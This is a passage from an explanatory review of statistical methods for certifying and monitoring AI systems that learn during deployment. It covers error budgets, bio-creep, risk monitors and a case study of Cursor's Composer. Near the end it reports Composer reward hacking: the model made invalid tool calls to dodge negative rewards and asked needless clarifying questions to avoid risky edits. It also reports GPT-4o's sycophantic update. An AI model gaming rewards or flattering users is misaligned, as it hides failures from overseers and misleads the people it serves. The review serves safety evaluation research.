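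In one experiment, researchers ran a program 2,000 times, and in each run it adjusted its settings for a set of numerical problems over 40 rounds. When the program accepted updates after a quick comparison on eight problems, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one update that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took almost nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each update also led to no bad approvals and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. The 64% in the example above assumes that every update is harmful and has the full 5% chance of passing, which evidently wasn't the case here.

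A strict budget also makes good updates fail. In another of their calculations, with at most 512 observations, a modest real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but a 4.6% chance at the allowance for a tenth test. Wu and colleagues also show that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, a system with a finite lifetime budget accepts only a finite number of updates. It eventually stops changing unless its tests can become more powerful.

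Their certificate normally applies to one frozen snapshot. They also describe a certificate for a training procedure, which would require testing the results of many fresh runs. This could cover future updates, but only on average, and a procedure with good average results can still occasionally produce a dangerous snapshot.

### Using the same test cases again

Reusing an old test set avoids collecting tens of thousands of new cases for each update, but later updates may then fit the test rather than the task. If a developer sees which cases failed, the next snapshot can memorize the answers. Even seeing only the scores can mislead the developer. Among 1,000 systems that answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will score about 55%, and a developer who keeps that one will still have a system that does no better than chance on new questions.

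Developers learn much less from a test that reports only "pass" or "fail". After 20 such results, a developer who reacts to each one could have submitted any of about a million snapshots, one for each possible history of results. The developer can safely reuse a test set that is large enough to cover all of them at once. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, this takes about 169,000 cases, compared with 1.2 million for 20 separate sets of 60,000. If the developer switches to a new set after the first pass, the only history that matters is repeated failure, and 60,000 cases are enough.

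ease.ml/ci, a tool for testing successive versions of a model, relies on this kind of calculation. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, instead reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. Neither method makes an old test set represent new conditions. A stored set of patient records can't test an update that uses a blood measurement nobody took at the time, a limitation that Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out for methods like the Ladder.

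If a system can reach only a small set of snapshots, one test set can cover them all in advance, whatever path the updates take. For 1,000 possible snapshots, about 99,000 test cases would be enough. For every setting of a network with a million 16-bit weights, the same calculation gives 110 billion. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines a similar question, whether the rule by which a system modifies itself keeps the reachable family of models statistically safe.

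*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. TRUST allows test cases to be reused, but corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when earlier versions of the agent have probably faced the same test case. The developer has to choose the size of the correction, and the guarantee fails if reuse inflates scores by more than that. In practice, it's hard to know how large the correction should be.

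TRUST limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful, rather than the chance of accepting any. With a 5% limit, a system that accepts 100 updates may accept about five harmful ones. This looser limit allows less strict tests, so more good updates pass. On question-answering and programming tests, when a system accepted every update with a higher score, 45.59% of the accepted updates were actually worse. TRUST reduced that share to 2.78% and the average of the largest drops in performance from about 5 percentage points to 0.05.

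The share also doesn't reflect how severe each failure is, so a disastrous update counts the same as one that is slightly too bad. Under the theorem, an update counts as harmful only if the loss reaches a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 20 accepted updates could each lose 0.9 points, making the system 18 points worse, and none would count as an error.

### Bio-creep

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. They may approve a new drug if trials show that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to be close to the last, the tenth can be far worse than the first.

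Feng and colleagues studied how this might happen with medical software that updates itself. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. They compared six approval policies:

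- *Fixed* keeps the first version forever.
- *Blind* approves everything.
- *Baseline* tests each new version against the first one.
- *Reset* tests it against the version now in use.
- *BAC* tests it against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- *BABR* does the same, but gives the developer more error budget after a version proves better than an earlier benchmark.

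In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each step looked acceptable, but two steps together made both measures worse. In the second, the proposals improved at first, then repeatedly declined and recovered. In the third, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset. The table shows the sensitivity of the approved versions, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity behaved similarly.

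| Policy | Steady decline: at the end | Cycles: at the end | Growing data: at the end | Growing data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Became useless | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

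Reset lost about 7 points during the steady decline because it compared each version only with the previous one. Baseline avoided this by comparing each version only with the first, but in the cycles this let the software get worse again after it had improved. Baseline ended with about half the gain that Reset, BAC and BABR kept. BAC and BABR avoided both problems by comparing new versions with all earlier approved ones.

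The last two columns show the drawback of this caution. With growing data, BAC ended within 1 point of Blind, but its average over time was almost 10 points lower because it approved improvements later. A final test would hardly show the difference, but patients who used the older versions in the meantime would have had more missed diagnoses.

BAC and BABR don't give a lifetime guarantee. In these simulations, the BAC limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps, which permits about one bad approval every 75 steps. The budget returns as old tests leave the window. An unlimited window would give a lifetime guarantee but would leave less and less budget for new updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts might do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

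The guarantees also apply only if the patients and the data source stay the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change over time, BAC approved versions that looked better only for a while. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. This is a serious limitation because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to update medical software.

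### Equal scores can hide unequal safety

All these methods compare updates on a score. If the score leaves out a kind of harm, they can't detect it, whatever their error budget. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *DoppelVet* that if two updates produce exactly the same test readings, any rule based on those readings makes the same decision about both. Moving the pass mark or recalibrating the scores doesn't help. The proof takes one line, since a function gives the same output for the same input, but the problem also occurs in practice.

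In one simulation by Duan and colleagues, a program has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The existing test recorded the task reward and the number of steps. Four candidate updates all got a reward of 50 in 5 steps. Two of them left the sushi alone and got a separate safety score of 50, while the other two disturbed it and scored 0. The researchers found pairs of updates with matching test results but different safety scores in four of the six simulated environments they examined.

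Their method, also called DoppelVet, searches for an alternative to each proposed update that gives the test the same readings but visibly behaves differently, then runs both from the same starting state. A language model compares the two records and judges whether the proposed update is riskier. It does this twice, with the records in opposite orders, because the order can influence its judgment. If the search finds no suitable alternative or the two judgments conflict, the agent keeps its current state. Any update that passes must also satisfy fixed checks before it takes effect.

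Duan and colleagues let 464 programs update themselves ten times. They counted how many fell below their original safety performance at any point and how many were below it at the end.

| Approval method | Worse than at the start at some point | Worse at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 18.32% | 7.97% |
| Verifier-as-Gatekeeper | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.43% | 0.00% |

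With the existing test, 141 programs got worse at some point, but only 36 were still worse at the end. A final test would therefore have missed about three quarters of the 141. It would also have shown no benefit from AgentDoG 1.5, a model that checks the agent's behaviour for risks, even though 56 fewer programs got worse at some point when it was used.

DoppelVet had no failures at the end, but by the rule of three, 464 results without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below about 0.65%, and only for programs like these. The gains are also smaller in a more realistic setting, where an agent used notes from earlier conversations to handle retail and airline customers. The agent broke a rule in 19.3% of conversations when DoppelVet chose the notes, compared with 22.7% when the existing test chose them.

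Duan and colleagues caution that preferring one update over another does not certify either as safe, because both twins may be dangerous in the same way. The comparison also depends on the harm being visible in the records. In the simple simulations, the strongest language models gained almost nothing from seeing the twin. Claude Opus 5 ranked harmful updates above harmless ones 99.4% of the time when it saw only the proposed update's record, and 99.6% of the time when it also saw the twin. The full record of behaviour was enough for these models in the simulations, but the twin still helped in the customer conversations.

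### Certificates for limited changes

A developer could also try to prove that an update changed the system only where it was supposed to. Regulators increasingly accept changes that developers declare in advance (see section 8), which assumes that such a proof is possible. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to provide one for language models. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can change it later. After training, a tester runs both versions on real traffic and measures how often their decisions differ outside the declared area, a rate the paper calls "leakage".

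Measuring leakage takes much less work than measuring risk because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If no decision changes in a fixed sample of 59 cases outside the area, leakage is below 5% with 95% confidence. Real updates change some decisions there, so testing them requires larger samples.

Most ordinary updates fail this test. When Usama and Qadir trained models on a particular subject or policy, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions switched between right and wrong. A test of average accuracy alone would have shown only a small improvement.

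Also training the new version to copy the old one's decisions on other inputs gave much better results. Updates then met a 5% leakage limit with a few hundred to a few thousand unlabeled cases. But this worked only for decisions such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's responses, so no update could pass.

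An old safety certificate could still hold after an update if few decisions changed, and leakage measures how many changed outside the declared area. When failures must be rare, 5% leakage is far too much. If the old version fails at most once in 10,000 cases, 5% leakage allows the new one to fail about 500 times in 10,000 outside the declared area. To keep the limit there at 2 in 10,000, leakage would have to be at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 cases without a single changed decision, which small numerical variations in the computer's calculations could make impossible. Inside the declared area, the old certificate doesn't apply, and the developer needs new tests with correct answers.

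A limit on the overall failure rate, like the averages in section 4, can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, considers AI systems that propose changes to monitoring rules, such as how quickly staff must respond to a hospital alarm. Suppose 2% of alarms are critical. If staff respond in time to 99% of the others but only half of the critical ones, the overall rate of timely responses is still 98%. Lanotte therefore requires separate evidence for protected cases, such as the critical alarms here. This evidence takes longer to collect, since 10,000 alarms would include only 200 critical ones, and even a perfect record on those would show only that their failure rate is below 1.5%.

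Lanotte's method uses cases that arrive after the AI has proposed a change, and it has an error budget for the system's whole lifetime, but its guarantee covers only the conditions under which those cases arose. Extending the guarantee past the point when the new rule takes effect requires assuming that conditions stay stable, which operators can check only by monitoring the system in use (see section 6).

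## How can the present risk of a changing system be measured while it runs?

Operators can estimate present risk from the system's recent errors, but only roughly, because each snapshot makes too few decisions to be judged alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a snapshot's risk is below 1% takes about 300 decisions without an error, and a system that updates after every case uses each snapshot only once. Operators therefore have to pool results from different snapshots. Pooling too many lets old results hide a recent change, but with too few, operators can mistake ordinary bad luck for a change.

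Operators with good methods and immediate feedback can detect a jump in risk from 0.1% to 90% within a few decisions, but they need thousands of decisions to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. No method can detect errors that leave no trace in the data.

Updating less often would give each snapshot a longer record. Sima and colleagues show that if risk falls steadily as a power of the number of cases, as learner A's does, a handful of well-timed updates keeps cumulative loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For 10,000 decisions, their schedule has updates at about decisions 136, 1,585 and 5,412. Learner A would make about 209 errors on this schedule instead of 99, but its last snapshot would make nearly 4,600 decisions with about 31 errors, few enough to put its risk below 1% with 95% confidence. However, this guarantee assumes independent cases from one distribution, which is when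 operators need monitoring least.

### Windows and fading weights

The running average counts every decision since the start equally, while a sliding window counts only the latest ones. Fading weights count all decisions but give each one less weight as it ages. With a fading factor of 0.999,

new estimate = 0.999 × old estimate + 0.001 × latest loss,

so a decision made 1,000 rounds ago has about 37% of the weight of the latest one.

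Learner C from section 1 errs 0.1% of the time for its first 9,900 decisions and 90% of the time after that. Suppose its operators raise an alarm when their estimate of its error rate goes above 1%.

| Method | Bad decisions before the expected estimate passes 1% | Chance of a false alarm in the first 9,900 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | 101 | 10% |
| Window of 1,000 | 11 | About 1 in a million |
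| Fading factor of 0.999 | 11 | Below 1 in a million |
| Window of 100 | 2 | 57% |

C makes about 91 errors in its bad period before the running average passes the limit. Nearly all of the running average's false alarms come in the first 100 decisions, when a single error puts it above 1%.

The 100-decision window reacts fastest, but two errors put it over the limit, and even a learner with a tenth of the permitted risk will probably make two errors within 100 decisions at some point. For learner B, whose risk is exactly 1%, 26% of windows are over the limit. If operators wait for four errors in a window instead, C's chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.15%, and C still triggers the alarm after four or five bad decisions. But this rule is much worse at detecting small changes, because a learner whose risk has doubled from 1% to 2% makes four or more errors in only 14% of windows.

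A short window of decisions provides too little evidence to certify a system. A hundred decisions without an error show only that the snapshots that made them had an average risk below about 3%.

### Scoring each case on two snapshots

A window throws old results away because they came from different snapshots. OEUVRE, the estimator that Pardeshi and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the old results and corrects them. It scores each new case on both the current snapshot and the previous one, before either has trained on it. If L_t is the estimate after case t, and ℓ_t and ℓ_{t−1} are the losses of the two snapshots on that case, then

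L_t = γ_t ℓ_t + (1 − γ_t)(L_{t−1} + ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}).

The second bracket is the old estimate plus the measured effect of the latest update. The weight γ_t, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older measurements lose influence on the estimate.

For example, suppose the old estimate is 0.20, and a hard case arrives on which the current snapshot has a loss of 0.50 and the previous one 0.53. With γ_t = 0.1, OEUVRE's new estimate is 0.203. Fading weights with the same γ would give 0.23, making the system look worse because the case was hard. OEUVRE largely cancels the difficulty of the case by comparing the two snapshots' losses on it.

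The method relies on the learner being stable, meaning that each additional training case changes its losses by a small and shrinking amount. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and these changes shrink to zero, the estimate converges to the current snapshot's risk. Earlier results for prequential averages required the snapshots to converge to a fixed limit. How fast the estimate converges depends on the learner. If the changes shrink as 1/t, where t is the number of cases, the typical error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√t. For ordinary online gradient descent, the changes shrink as 1/√t and the error only as 1/t^(1/4). After 10,000 cases, these error rates are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors, and an estimate that could be off by 0.1 is too imprecise to check a 1% limit.

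Error counts fit the theory badly because the loss on a single case can only change by 0 or 1. When learner C turns bad, the new snapshot will probably get a case wrong that the previous one would have got right, and the estimate will jump from almost 0 to about 1. The estimate would jump just as far after a harmless update that changed one decision in a thousand, if the next case happened to be one of those affected.

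Pardeshi and colleagues tested OEUVRE on simulated regression, on weighting expert advice, and on neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared it with windows and fading weights whose settings they chose afterwards using the true loss, which no operator could do. OEUVRE mostly matched or beat these methods. With 8 test cases per step instead of 128, an adaptive window did better than OEUVRE on one of the two digit datasets.

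The tuned methods were more accurate on four datasets that drift over time. The table shows the root mean squared error of each estimate, so lower is better. The exponential moving average is the fading formula above.

| Dataset | Running average | Best window | Best exponential moving average | OEUVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes | 0.0293 | 0.0142 | 0.0138 | 0.0158 |
| Bike sharing | 0.0054 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
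| Chick weights | 0.0520 | 0.0155 | 0.0151 | 0.0171 |
| Wine quality | 0.0230 | 0.0151 | 0.0163 | 0.0193 |

OEUVRE was 6% to 28% less accurate than the best alternative, but it needed no tuning. The running average's error was up to three times as large. In the chick weights data, where the loss rose quickly, every method underestimated it on average. This is a problem for a safety monitor, which would underestimate the risk just when the system is getting worse.

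OEUVRE also requires a measure of how the previous snapshot would have performed. In bandit problems like those in section 3, this can't be observed when the two snapshots choose different options.

### Bounds that hold at every look

Before shutting a system down, an operator needs to know how far an estimate of its risk could be from the truth. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, like the ordinary tests in section 5, becomes unreliable if the analyst checks it again after every case, as a monitor does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with coin tosses and an ordinary bound designed to fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when checked once, but when they checked it repeatedly between 20 and 1,000 tosses, the share of runs with at least one failure soon rose well above 10%.

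A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each case, with a stated chance that all of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore stop at any time, even for reasons that depend on the data, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains. Dividing an error budget among the looks, as in section 5, would also work, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it gave looser bounds than a method based on bets, because dividing the budget doesn't account for how much data successive looks share.

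Their alarm compares two bounds. Before release, the tester calculates an upper bound U on the model's risk from held-out cases. In use, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound L_t on the average risk so far. The alarm goes off when

L_t > U + tolerance.

If the true average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. The proof requires independent cases and a bounded loss, but the distribution may keep changing. In the simulations, 1,000 held-out cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. The monitor therefore raised an alarm only when there was enough evidence that the risk was more than about 7.5 points above the measured error. For a certificate with a fixed limit, the operator can use that limit in place of U plus the tolerance.

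The alarm responds only to changes that do harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of digits in several ways. Only one distortion, moving the digits, consistently caused a large loss of accuracy, although to a person it is arguably the mildest. A monitor that detected any change in the images would have reacted to harmless distortions too.

Podkopaev and Ramdas assumed that the model stays fixed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended their method to models that keep updating. Its monitor bounds the average of the snapshots' risks, taking each snapshot's risk at the time it was in use. The mathematics comes from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), which bounds a running average. That bound amounts to the online-to-batch theorem of section 2, extended to hold at all times simultaneously.

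That average is the wrong quantity for learner C. It doesn't exceed 1% until the 101st bad decision, so any earlier alarm would count as false. Better mathematics can't produce a correct alarm sooner, because the average is still within the limit until then.

To catch a recent change, the operator can start a new test at every decision and raise an alarm when any of them succeeds. The tester starts each test with 1 unit and bets as in section 5, but against the claim that every snapshot has a risk of at most 1%. An error multiplies the money by 90, and a correct decision multiplies it by about 0.1. If the claim is true, the money in each test doesn't grow on average, whatever the updates do. If the alarm goes off when any test reaches 10,000 units, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 decisions. Three errors in a row turn 1 unit into 729,000, so C usually triggers the alarm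 after three or four bad decisions.

This bet suits a jump to 90%. For a rise to 2%, the best bet only doubles the money after an error, and the alarm takes roughly 2,400 decisions. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay also gets longer as the increase in risk gets smaller. A tester who doesn't know which increase to expect can split the money between the two bets, which makes the delay slightly longer. Restarting the tests gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting them will eventually raise a false alarm.

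The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the system is safe. These guarantees limit alarms when the risk is acceptable, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy them. A certificate therefore also needs an upper bound on the risk.

### Adjusting the error rate

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a system can change its behaviour after each error. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, applied this idea to systems that answer with a set of possible values, such as a range for tomorrow's share-price volatility. A miss occurs when the true value is outside the set. The operator chooses a target miss rate α, and the system uses an adjustable level α_t to decide how large to make the set. A lower α_t gives a larger set. After each round,

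α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data at all, the miss rate over T rounds differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set includes every possible value, so a miss is impossible and the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the level falls. Because the level stays near this range, the upward and downward steps must nearly cancel, which keeps the proportion of misses close to the target. With a target of 10% and a starting level of α_1 = 10%, the proportion after 10,000 rounds is within 0.905/50, or 1.8 percentage points, of the target,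 so the system misses between 819 and 1,181 times.

This guarantee limits cumulative loss, and it permits long runs of misses. After enough hits, the level reaches 1.0005. The system can then miss 223 times in a row before the level falls below 0. If it next has 2,007 hits, the level returns to 1.0005 and the cycle can repeat, with a long-run miss rate of exactly 10%. A step size ten times larger shortens the longest run to 23 misses, but the sets then swing between very small and very large. The guarantee also allows a system whose answers are useless because its sets include every value in nine rounds out of ten and none in the tenth, which is still a 10% miss rate.

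In practice the method can do much better than this. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and measured the miss rate over the 500 trading days around each date. The rate varied no more than it would have if each day had carried an independent 10% chance of a miss. With a fixed level, the predictions for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis.

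Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds the miss rate over shorter periods if a small change in the level never changes the chance of a miss by much. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a forecasting software package, notes that long-run calibration doesn't imply coverage in every local window. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) states that it doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time either. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a guarantee at each time requires some assumptions about the data. In *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, Lai and Raskutti (2026) make the sets narrower by adjusting them to the kind of case, but their coverage guarantee is still for the long run.

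An operator who gets immediate feedback can still limit the number of misses in every window by sometimes giving up a useful answer. To allow at most 20 misses in any 100 rounds, the system returns every possible value, or passes the case to a person, whenever the last 99 rounds already contain 20 misses. This works on any data, but in a bad period people could end up handling most of the cases.

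### Late and missing labels

The examples so far have assumed that the operator learns immediately whether each decision was right. Suppose instead that labels take 30 days to arrive and learner C makes 100 decisions a day. After it starts failing, it will make 3,000 decisions, about 2,700 of them wrong, before the first label from that period arrives. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use labels that arrive late in batches without raising more false alarms, but it can't detect a change before the labels arrive.

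Labels that never arrive are a bigger problem. If 80% of decisions get a label and 0.5% of those are errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20.4%. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets. Misses in rounds without a label are never observed, so more data of the same kind can't narrow the range. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how the unlabelled cases compare with the labelled ones.

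The missing cases often differ from the recorded ones. A bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. People who follow bad medical advice may not connect their illness with it, and people who were deceived may not know. If users report only one error in five, the true error rate can reach 5% before a monitor set to a reported rate of 1% raises an alarm. Operators can avoid relying on reports by checking a random sample of decisions, but if they check only one in ten, the system will make about ten times as many decisions before they detect a given increase in risk as it would if they checked every one.

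Schirmer and colleagues tried to measure risk without any labels. They studied models that adapt to unlabelled inputs, and used each model's own uncertainty as a sign of error. Suppose the monitor flags 12% of cases in use as doubtful, and in the original test data it flagged 3% of all cases although the model was right. The error rate in use is then estimated to be at least about 9%. This lower limit is valid as long as false flags have not become more common in use, or undetected errors make up for the increase.

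The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on strongly distorted photographs for all four adaptation methods in the main comparison, and raised none on ordinary photographs. It also detected a model that had collapsed and was giving every image the same label. But for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, the uncertainty signal failed under severe distortion, and the researchers had to replace it. Checking whether a signal is valid still requires labels. The experiments allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

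### Decisions that change the data

Monitoring becomes harder when the system's decisions affect the cases it receives next, as with the fraud filter in section 2. Researchers call this effect performative prediction. A snapshot then has two risks, one on the data that earlier snapshots produced and one on the data it will produce itself. A test on stored cases measures only the first.

Suppose a navigation app predicts how long a journey along a road will take. Longer predictions send more drivers elsewhere, so when the app predicts m minutes, the journey takes 40 − 0.5m minutes. In the first week it predicts 30 and the journey takes 25. The developer retrains the app to predict 25, which is exactly right for the first week's journeys. More drivers now choose the road, and the journey takes 27.5 minutes. If the developer retrains the app this way every week, the error halves each week and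 the prediction settles at about 26.7.

If drivers react more strongly, so that the journey takes 70 − 1.5m minutes, the errors grow instead, from 5 minutes in the first week to 7.5 in the second and 11.25 in the third. The record of errors in use shows this growth, but a final test on the previous week's journeys shows an error of zero after every retraining.

The recorded error rate can also mislead when the system's predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose a hospital system predicts that certain patients won't recover, and doctors therefore treat them less. More of them die, so the predictions look accurate and the monitor shows a low error rate. To discover the harm, someone would have to treat some of these patients regardless of the prediction, or measure deaths instead of accuracy.

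Performative effects also break the assumption of independent cases made by Podkopaev and Ramdas and by Schirmer and colleagues. Bets against a limit on each snapshot's risk remain valid, because they allow that risk to depend on everything that happened before. But they test the risk only on cases the system has met, and the next update may produce different ones.

### Harm before the alarm

Even an ideal monitor can raise an alarm only after some errors have occurred. In the example of a rise from 1% to 2%, the 2,400 decisions before the alarm include about 48 errors, twice as many as the limit allows. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm, and suggest allowing more false alarms to speed up detection.

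Human response time adds to this. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes 300,000 more while an operator spends five minutes investigating. It needs to switch automatically to a safe fallback, such as an earlier snapshot that passed its tests and still suits current conditions. If a single error can kill someone, even an automatic switch comes too late, and the protection has to act before each decision, as the safety filters in section 3 do.

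## How are AI systems that learn from deployment evaluated today?

Companies mostly evaluate these systems one version at a time. They test each new version, release it, and watch how users react. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this every few hours with a model that learns from its users. But the published results mainly measure how useful the system is, and they can improve while the system becomes less safe.

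Most AI assistants don't change their weights during use, but many store memories or skills, which also makes them online learners. Since 2025, several experiments have found that agents become less safe as they accumulate experience, even when all of it comes from harmless tasks. It is unclear whether the leading laboratories test for this before they release a model.

### A new snapshot every five hours

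Cursor's model, Composer, writes and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains it on real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current snapshot of the model. It turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights to increase those rewards. It then runs the new snapshot on several test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

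Earlier systems that learned from users didn't always have such a check. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of these messages only repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so it's hard to know how much it had learned.

Cursor updates Composer in tested batches, as in the third arrangement in section 1, so each snapshot builds up a long record. If an interaction uses 100,000 tokens, two billion tokens would cover 20,000 interactions. If none of them contained a certain kind of failure, the rule of three would put the snapshot's rate of that failure below about 1 in 6,700 interactions. But Cursor would replace the snapshot just as this result became available.

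The record also covers only failures that are found quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a security hole takes a month to be found, up to 144 newer snapshots could have been deployed by then.

At this pace, there could be about 1,750 updates a year. Under the error budget in section 5, the year's last update would need about 184,000 failure-free trials to show that it fails at most once in 10,000 cases. Jackson and colleagues don't give the size of Cursor's test suites or say how large a drop counts as significant.

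Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. It reports that real-time training of Composer 1.5 had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Unlike the monitoring methods in section 6, an A/B test remains fair if users start to bring harder tasks, because both groups are affected. But these are the company's own figures, and it published them without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If 10% of interactions had led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%. A test would need about 140,000 interactions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

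None of these figures measures safety. An edit with a security hole counts as a success if the user keeps it.

Real users don't see the errors that Cursor's Composer model makes early in training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, which is about the later Composer 2, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the model first learns in simulated coding sessions because people won't use a bad model and so would give it no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, adds that a strange answer matters much more when it reaches a real user.

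Cassano also says the model sometimes behaves differently in a simulated environment, where it tries tricks that earn more reward. A good score in simulation may therefore overstate how well a snapshot will do in use. Cursor was still updating the live model every few hours at the time of the podcast, but Cassano expected updates to become less frequent as the model took on longer tasks.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

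Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing what its designers want. The first involved the tools that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

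For example, suppose Composer fails 20 tasks out of 100, then starts making invalid calls on 15 of those 20. Because invalid calls are discarded, the training data now contains 80 successes and 5 failures. The recorded success rate rises from 80% to 94%, although users get no more work done. Cumulative loss calculated from this data would improve too. A final test that counted every unfinished task as a failure would show no improvement, but one that discarded invalid calls would also leave out the 15 failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor discovered the problem.

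In the second case, Composer asked too many clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward function gave it no incentive to stop asking. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

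A final score for edit quality could have gone up during this period because Composer was avoiding the riskiest edits. A test that gave clear instructions and counted any question as a failure could have shown the problem, but the change between snapshots might have been too small to notice. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical in which each version is 1% less safe than the last. A check on one version would miss this, but after 50 versions the loss is about 40%. With an update every five hours, this bio-creep would take about ten days.

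Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who are trying to get work done will object. The paper adds that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This argument is reasonable when code visibly fails to run, but much weaker when users like an answer that is bad for them.

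### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users' ratings had influenced its training, but OpenAI released it as a fixed snapshot, so it wasn't a continuous learner like Composer.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

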